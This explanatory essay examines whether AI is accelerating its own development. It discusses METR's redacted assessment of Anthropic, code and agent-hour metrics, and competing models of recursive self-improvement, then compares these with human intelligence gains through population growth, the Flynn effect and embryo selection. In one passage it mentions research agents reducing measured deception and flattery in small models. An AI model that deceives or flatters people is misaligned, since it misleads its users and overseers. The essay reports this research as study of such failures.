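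Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress but argues that it would still accelerate. If a lack of human data makes every step take 50 percent longer, steps of 12, 6 and 3 months become 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the last. This holds only if the percentage stays the same. If good examples become harder to produce as AI gets further ahead of people, and the delay doubles at every step, the acceleration disappears. AI systems can already practise beyond human level where a program can check the answers, so the slowdown is probably smallest in mathematics and programming and largest where results are slow or hard to judge.

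Some limits would apply even to a perfect reasoner. It would still have to run experiments to learn facts that don't follow from what it already knows, and it could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. Chaotic systems such as the weather would also be hard to predict, because tiny measurement errors grow into large forecast errors, and reasoning can't replace missing measurements. Ord adds that the behaviour of other agents may be just as hard to predict. These limits vary by task, so an AI system could keep getting better at proving theorems long after its weather forecasts had stopped improving.

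## What has been measured where AI helps to build AI

AI now does a large part of the work at the companies that develop it, so researchers can look for its effect on the pace of progress instead of only modelling it. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training runs, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

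The main measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it had risen since.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
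| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old pace, or nearly two years' worth in one year. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

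METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at only 1.1 to 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. As *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI played a larger part when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

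### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

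This affects the 80 percent figure most. Readers can examine a graph of index scores, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the assessment, points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about the division. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

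Anthropic's own public estimate had been slightly lower. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

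This small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic has reasons to prefer either answer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress more than regulators do.

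### Code, agent hours and opinions

The companies' own reports mostly measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

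Eight times as much code could still mean a large gain. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that it would more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. As a rough illustration, if coding has a weight of one third in research output, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the output. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the true gain is smaller.

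In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

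People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey by METR (2026), AI users reported working three times as fast, at the median, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because a person who uses AI to build ten charts in an hour may have needed only two. The same respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

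Even careful surveys of this kind are weak evidence. When Anthropic cited an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In previous research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

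OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures. Its best-known figure is 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in the research organisation. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this figure measures only running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

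### Strong at carrying out research, weaker at judging it

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a program can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

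Agents can also run a longer project if its goal is clear. Anthropic gave a group of them the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 percent matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

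Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues got a similar result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Their agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Here too, the people running the study had defined what counted as success before the agents started.

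Performance is uneven even among well-defined tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports on a second set of figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that the work is good. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

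Models are weakest at deciding what is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it, so general progress had not improved this kind of judgment.

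Anthropic has a more encouraging result on smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The increase is informative, but the percentages don't show how the models compare with researchers in general, because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The judge was also related to the models it judged, and AI models may favour answers like their own.

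Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness would be especially harmful in a feedback loop, because a system that can't recognise better ideas may not use them to build its successor.

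### One speed-up or many

AI can speed up research without making the pace keep rising. If AI doubles the speed of research once and adds no further speedup, progress continues at twice the old pace for as long as the other inputs keep growing as before. Suppose instead that every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, makes AI good enough to double the speed of research again. The table shows how long each successive two years' worth would take.

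| Progress, measured at the old pace | One-off doubling of speed | Speed doubles after every step |
|---|---|---|
| First two years' worth | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| All four | 4 years | Under 2 years |

METR's result is good evidence for premise 4, that AI can help improve AI, at least while people still direct the work. It is much weaker evidence for premise 5, that each gain makes the next one quicker, because METR measured about twelve months and the two columns are identical for the first twelve months.

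Anthropic argues that the acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people could set the directions, which is a few percent of the work, and leave the rest to AI. This doesn't follow, because if people must do a fixed 5 percent of the work, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 20 times, however good AI becomes at everything else. That would be an enormous change, but for the acceleration to compound indefinitely, the human share has to keep shrinking, so AI has to get better at the kind of judgment that TASTE and Epoch AI found weak.

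Anthropic's acceleration could be a one-off for several reasons. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report appeared. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, a year later than OpenAI. The writer notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that the pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to coding agents, which were still poor then. Each company has sped up once, and the industry as a whole isn't moving at four times its original pace.

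If so, the faster pace may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth in the time horizon, then about tenfold a year, would slow during 2026 or 2027, because companies could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. This explanation is consistent with METR's view that other factors contributed to the change in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's view of what sustains the pace today. The evidence that could decide between them is redacted.

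A large new model could also have caused a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump fits well if the slope after it is also about 1.6 times as steep as before. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled relative to the old one. Progressively steeper lines would be a sign of compounding, but the margins of error are wide enough that the pattern could be noise.

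Hiring is another possible cause. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest cause and the other as one of the two biggest.

Tadepalli suspects that METR gives AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

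software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

With computing fixed, doubling the pace of software progress requires about 3.5 times as much labour. If the company increases labour and computing in proportion, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half. METR is confident that training runs did not grow unusually fast, but that doesn't rule out a contribution from added computing, because experiments use computing too.

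The argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its experiments in this way, and one could reply that AI still contributed by making the extra chips worth buying. But an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, and AI that speeds up research only when a company also buys more chips couldn't sustain it.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra thinks METR's report is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the idea that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that.

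If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from software. Suppose compute and software each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, software must then add three units a year, three times as many as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 to account for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share in it.

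Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after some months the necessary gain in labour would be perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

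Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. By default, Cotra expects AI to speed researchers up further as it improves, and thinks the result could compound very quickly. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year".

The table of one-off and compounding growth shows how that could happen. If the speed had doubled by October 2026 and kept doubling after each step, the next six years' worth of progress would take ten and a half months. But extending Cotra's reasoning also shows how much AI would have to contribute. The following figures again assume that software and training compute contributed equally in the past, and they ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

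| Overall pace, relative to before | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

Each further doubling of the pace takes about five times as much labour as the one before. AI might supply that labour, since better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. But when labour and experiments are equally important, an explosion on fixed hardware requires r to exceed 2, a stricter condition derived by Whitfill and Wu. The central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, with a wide range on both sides. Under Cotra's assumptions, the present speed-up of researchers therefore looks very large, but an endless series of further speed-ups looks rather uncertain.

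There is little evidence that researchers are speeding up at such a rate. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 4 times in March and about 12 times in the autumn, which would be a threefold rise in well under a year. But the March figure comes from a poll and the autumn figure from informal remarks, and respondents to METR's survey expected much slower growth.

Surprise at METR's findings is also some evidence that existing models of the feedback were too pessimistic. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecast that turns out too low for one year weakens the case for trusting the more cautious models, though it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising the next year.

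### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion six weeks earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he questions whether even fully automated AI research would run away, because on the best current data the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

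Naam argues, in part, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra agrees with the second point, which is why the estimate for labour rises from 9 times to 10. They disagree about whether the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of further progress.

In September Naam saw no sign of acceleration, but METR has since measured a speed-up at the company best placed to show one. This contradicts Naam's reading of the record but doesn't refute Naam's conclusion, because a one-off speed-up would be compatible with a weak feedback loop.

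Cunningham and colleagues estimated in a calibration that each point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by about 9 percent, and that a self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15 percent per point. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. Over a year, 9 percent per point compounds to a 12-fold gain in productivity, and 15 percent to a 58-fold gain. Cotra infers a gain of about 10-fold and the staff report 12-fold, both far below 58-fold.

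If one point on Anthropic's index equals about one point on Epoch's, even the most optimistic figures from inside Anthropic match the weaker loop, in which progress would slow down again without more people or chips. Some of the tenfold gain probably came before October 2025, which makes the gain per point even smaller. Naam therefore seems right that the loop did not yet sustain itself in 2026. But in this calibration the loop falls short by a factor of about 1.6, not 5 to 10, and that gap could close if each new model helps researchers more than the last. Both percentages are rough.

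### Measurements that could decide between them

Anthropic's index should rise by about 15 points between October 2026 and April 2027 if the company's speed-up was a one-off, and by about 29 if the speed doubles after every two years' worth of progress, as in the earlier table. Slower compounding would produce a rise between these two figures and take longer to recognise. OpenAI has begun to report its own version of the index, which could provide a check, particularly on whether the whole field is accelerating or only a company that was catching up.

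The index may not stay reliable for long enough. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on more and more of the index's benchmarks, and scores near a ceiling rise slowly however fast the models are improving. New benchmarks have the opposite problem because their designers choose tasks just beyond the current models, and dprkay suspects that this alone tends to produce straight lines.

Anthropic could settle part of the argument by releasing what it redacted. Its estimates of algorithmic progress would show whether software is improving two or three times as fast as before. Figures for the computing used in experiments would test Tadepalli's explanation, and the dates when each kind of training expanded would test nostalgebraist's. Better evidence on researchers' productivity would require an experiment, such as randomly assigning projects to teams with either the newest model or the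 previous one. Anthropic could repeat the experiment with each release to see whether the gains in productivity from one model to the next are growing or shrinking.

In an August 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms instead of test scores. Unlike benchmarks, such records have no maximum score, but a burst of discoveries may come from AI working through a backlog of problems that were already within reach. Compounding would require the rate of discovery to keep rising after AI had cleared the backlog.

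## Whether human intelligence could accelerate in the same way

Good's argument doesn't depend on the minds being artificial. If more intelligent people found better ways of making people intelligent, and each round were quicker than the last, human intelligence would accelerate too. Humanity as a whole may already have accelerated in a similar way, although through an increase in the number of minds rather than in the ability of each one.

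### More people, more ideas

An idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it, so a larger population can afford more ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with the assumption of Thomas Malthus that population grows until technology can support no more people. Let P be the population, g each person's research productivity, and α the percentage by which output rises when 1 percent more people work the same land. Then

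growth rate of technology = g × P

growth rate of population = g/(1 − α) × P.

When α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. The population's growth is singular because its growth rate is proportional to its size.

Kremer fitted the second equation to population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The table compares that fit with the growth rates in Kremer's data, and its last row uses United Nations estimates.

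| Year | Population | Growth rate from the fit | Estimated growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 4.3% | 0.8% |

Starting from the 1960 population, the fitted equation predicts an infinite population in 2023. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did a similar calculation and got Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the equation forecast world population fairly well until about 1993.

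Kremer also looked for evidence that population drives technology. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World off from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions with more land, and so presumably larger early populations, had more advanced technology. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. If population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. This result is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to domesticate.

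The long-run data are weaker than the close fit implies. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single jump in the growth rate explains the record at least as well as a long period of hyperbolic growth. One reader replied that a model with separate jumps has more adjustable parameters and still fits the years after 1500 badly, when the data are best. Both sides agree that growth accelerated for several centuries, which shows that a feedback through people is possible.

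While food limited the population, technological growth could accelerate even with low returns to research. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to E^λ × A^(−β), where E is research effort and A is the level of technology. If 1 percent better technology feeds 3 percent more people, and effort rises in proportion to population, E grows as the cube of A. Growth then accelerates whenever 3λ is greater than β, so the returns to research, r = λ/β, need only exceed one third. AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips multiply only in proportion to A, so their threshold is 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy implies an r of about 0.3, close to the one-third threshold. Garfinkel likewise found that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data.

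### Why the population feedback stopped

Technology kept improving after 1960, but it no longer increased the population at the same rate, as Kremer's fuller model predicts. Populations can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaces them and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education.

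Women had five children on average in 1950. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the current average at 2.24, and a stable population needs about 2.1. Economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility had probably already fallen below that level. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN expects (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

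Rising income can't fully explain the fall in fertility. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reprints an abstract in which two economists find the fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They suspect that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) found no rebound in places where women's lifetime number of children had fallen low.

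The number of researchers can still rise for decades as more countries educate more of their people. But the share of people who do research can't exceed 100 percent, so this only postpones the limit that a shrinking population sets.

### Getting better at getting better

Fewer people could still produce more ideas if they worked together better. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, spent most of his career on this possibility. He divided an organisation's work into three levels. In a hospital, A-level work is treating patients, B-level work is finding better treatments, and C-level work is finding better ways to test and spread new treatments. C-level work speeds up every later improvement. Engelbart said that good C-level work raised a group's "collective IQ". He expected groups to progress exponentially if they used the tools they had improved to improve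 those tools again.

Engelbart never published a way to measure this effect, so nobody can check his prediction directly. The indirect evidence is discouraging, because Moore's law has needed ever more researchers to keep going, even though they have since gained email, search engines, shared databases and much of the software he imagined. These tools may have kept the number of researchers from rising even faster. But C-level work accelerates progress only if methods improve faster than problems get harder, and in chip-making they did not.

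### A century of rising test scores

Measured intelligence has risen within living memory without anyone aiming for it. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Two large meta-analyses found a rise of about three IQ points a decade over the past century, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. IQ ranks people within a reference group, so the rise shows only when people take a test calibrated on an earlier generation.

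An IQ gain of three points a decade adds up to 30 points in a century. At that rate, an average person from 1920 would score about 70 today, near the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Flynn thought it absurd to take this literally, since people in 1920 ran businesses and followed the rules of baseball. The gains were probably in something narrower than intelligence as a whole.

The pattern of the gains supports this. They were about twice as large for solving unfamiliar problems as for knowledge and vocabulary. Psychologists infer a general factor, called g, from people's tendency to do well or badly on all kinds of mental test. If g had risen, the gains should be largest on the tests most closely tied to it. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), a study of children aged 7 to 15, found no such pattern. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that test scores in Austria rose between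 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened. People may have become more specialised, with larger gains in some skills than in others. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that higher scores don't mean that younger generations are "smarter" in practice.

The rise has also slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries. A systematic review found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that German students' reasoning with figures declined between 2012 and 2022, using a test that measured the same ability throughout (*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*). Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, then fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. Some of that decline may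 come from calculator use and from outdated words in the test, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*.

A few researchers blame the reversal on less intelligent people having more children. The Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in 2018 by comparing brothers, who have the same parents. Both the rise and the fall appeared within families, so changes in who has children can't be the main cause.

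The Flynn effect may have involved a feedback loop. In 2001 the economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed that people who reason slightly better choose more demanding books, jobs and friends, which improve their reasoning further, and that they also make other people's surroundings more demanding. If each point gained this way led to another half point, an initial gain of one point would grow to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., approaching a total of two points. A runaway rise would require each point to produce at least one more. Gains of a few points a decade, followed by a standstill or a decline, look like the weaker kind of loop.

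Robin Hanson gave a general reason to expect this in a 1998 exchange on the Singularity. He argued that people make the easiest and most useful improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder, and greater intelligence may only make up for the added difficulty. In places with severe iodine deficiency, for example, iodised salt costs a few cents per person per year and may raise children's IQ by about 12 points, but a child who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more. Schooling, vaccination and the removal of lead from petrol had their largest effects where conditions had been worst, and a country can't repeat those gains.

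### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection doesn't depend on curing a deficiency. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and let the embryos grow for about five days. They can then remove a few cells from each, read the DNA and add up thousands of tiny genetic effects into a predicted score. The parents choose which embryo to transfer. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

expected gain = (expected best of n) × (usable spread among siblings).

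The first term depends only on the number of embryos and is measured in standard deviations. The best of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. Using ten times as many embryos therefore increases the gain by much less than a factor of ten.

The second term is how much the siblings differ in the part of IQ that the genetic score can predict:

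usable spread = 15 × √(s/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and s is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score captures. We divide by 2 because siblings vary genetically about half as much as the whole population.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points on average (1.54 × 7.5). This assumes that the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which would be the case if additive genetic effects explained half of the variation in IQ and a genetic score captured all of them. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) estimates that the common genetic variants used in such scores could explain about 33 percent of the variation, and derives an upper bound of about 9 points. Today's scores explain much less of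 the variation.

| Share of variation captured | Usable spread | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's ideal case) | 7.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% | 6.1 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that screening embryos with the genetic scores of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. They also tested the method on height, which is easier to predict, in large families with grown children. In most of those families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest. Real patients would gain less, because many have fewer than ten usable embryos and not every transfer leads to a birth. Part of a score's predictive power in the population also comes from the homes that parents provide,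 and this part doesn't differ between siblings.

Companies now sell embryo selection for intelligence. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that the US start-up Heliospect was offering to rank embryos by predicted IQ and claimed an average gain of more than six points from ten embryos. By the formula, that requires a genetic score that captures about 14 percent of the variation in IQ. Two other companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, became prominent in 2025. Both include intelligence in the embryo reports they offer to couples in the United States. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had advised in 2024 that doctors should not yet offer selection by such scores. At the end of 2026, children chosen in this way are still too young for a meaningful IQ test, so the claimed gains come from calculations and from comparisons between adult siblings.

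### Why the rounds can't get shorter

If parents everywhere selected embryos using a genetic score good enough to add 5 points per generation, the gain would be about 2 points a decade, because a generation takes at least 25 years. That is less than the Flynn effect produced without any selection. Even Shulman and Bostrom's ideal case would add only 4.6 points a decade.

More importantly, the generation time would stay at about 25 years, however clever each generation became. A child born in 2027 could begin to improve genetic prediction in about 2052, and that scientist's children would need just as long to grow up. Ord showed that growth can't become singular unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Progress could in principle speed up if each generation gained more than the one before, but selection tends to use up genetic variation, so later gains should shrink unless new variants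 appear.

Scientists may one day be able to select over generations of cells instead. They would derive eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, combine them into embryos, select the embryos with the best scores, derive new stem cells from those, and repeat. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called this "in vitro eugenics", and his abstract in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* describes producing several human generations in the laboratory. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, compared with 250 years for ten ordinary human generations.

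The missing step is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs this way in 2016 and obtained healthy, fertile pups. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs differently, by moving the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg. Only about 9 percent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm was 2033, according to the EA Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection*. The same entry cites surveys in which only 13 to 28 percent of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence.

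Even if the method worked, its results would be very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom put the upper limit on gains at 65 IQ points for five rounds of best-of-ten selection and 130 for ten rounds. A gain of 130 points from the average would give an IQ of 230, which has no meaning as a ranking because no one has ever come close to it. A genetic score fitted to existing people could also fail for such unusual combinations of genes, and errors in the cells' DNA could build up from round to round.

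This method would shorten each round of selection, but not the time it takes for a child to grow up and help improve the method. Even after ten quick rounds, a woman would still have to carry the embryo to term and the child would still have to reach adulthood. Intelligence would therefore make one large jump about every 30 years, and all the improvements in between would come from people who are already adults.

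### How much more intelligent scientists discover

A jump in intelligence would still matter if it greatly increased the number of discoveries. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971 and follows people who scored in the top 1 percent on reasoning tests at about age 13. Those in the top quarter were several times as likely as those in the bottom quarter to publish scientific research as adults, and about three times as likely to hold a patent. Measured ability therefore continues to predict scientific work far above the average, with no sign of a level at which it stops doing so.

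The relationship is much weaker among people who are already scientists. Alan Bayer and John Folger found in 1966 that the IQs of American biochemists had almost no correlation with how often other scientists cited their work. The two findings are compatible because universities had already selected the biochemists for ability, so their scores varied little. Those with lower scores had probably got in because of other unusual strengths, such as persistence. Neither study tested whether raising people's intelligence would lead to more discoveries.

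Small changes in the average have large effects at the top of a bell curve. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 on today's scale would almost triple, from 0.13 to 0.38 percent. But IVF accounts for only about 2.6 percent of US births. If only those children gained 5 points, the number above 145 would grow by about 5 percent.

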